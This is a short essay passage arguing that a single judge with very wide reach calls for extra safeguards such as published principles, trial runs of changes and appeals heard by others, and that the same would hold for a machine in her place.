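A sensible country would want her to publish her principles, test any major change on a few cases first, and let other people hear appeals. It might decide that nobody should have the job. These precautions would make sense even though her error rate and total errors were no higher than before. Her reach therefore makes her different in kind from an ordinary judge, and the same would be true of a machine in her place.
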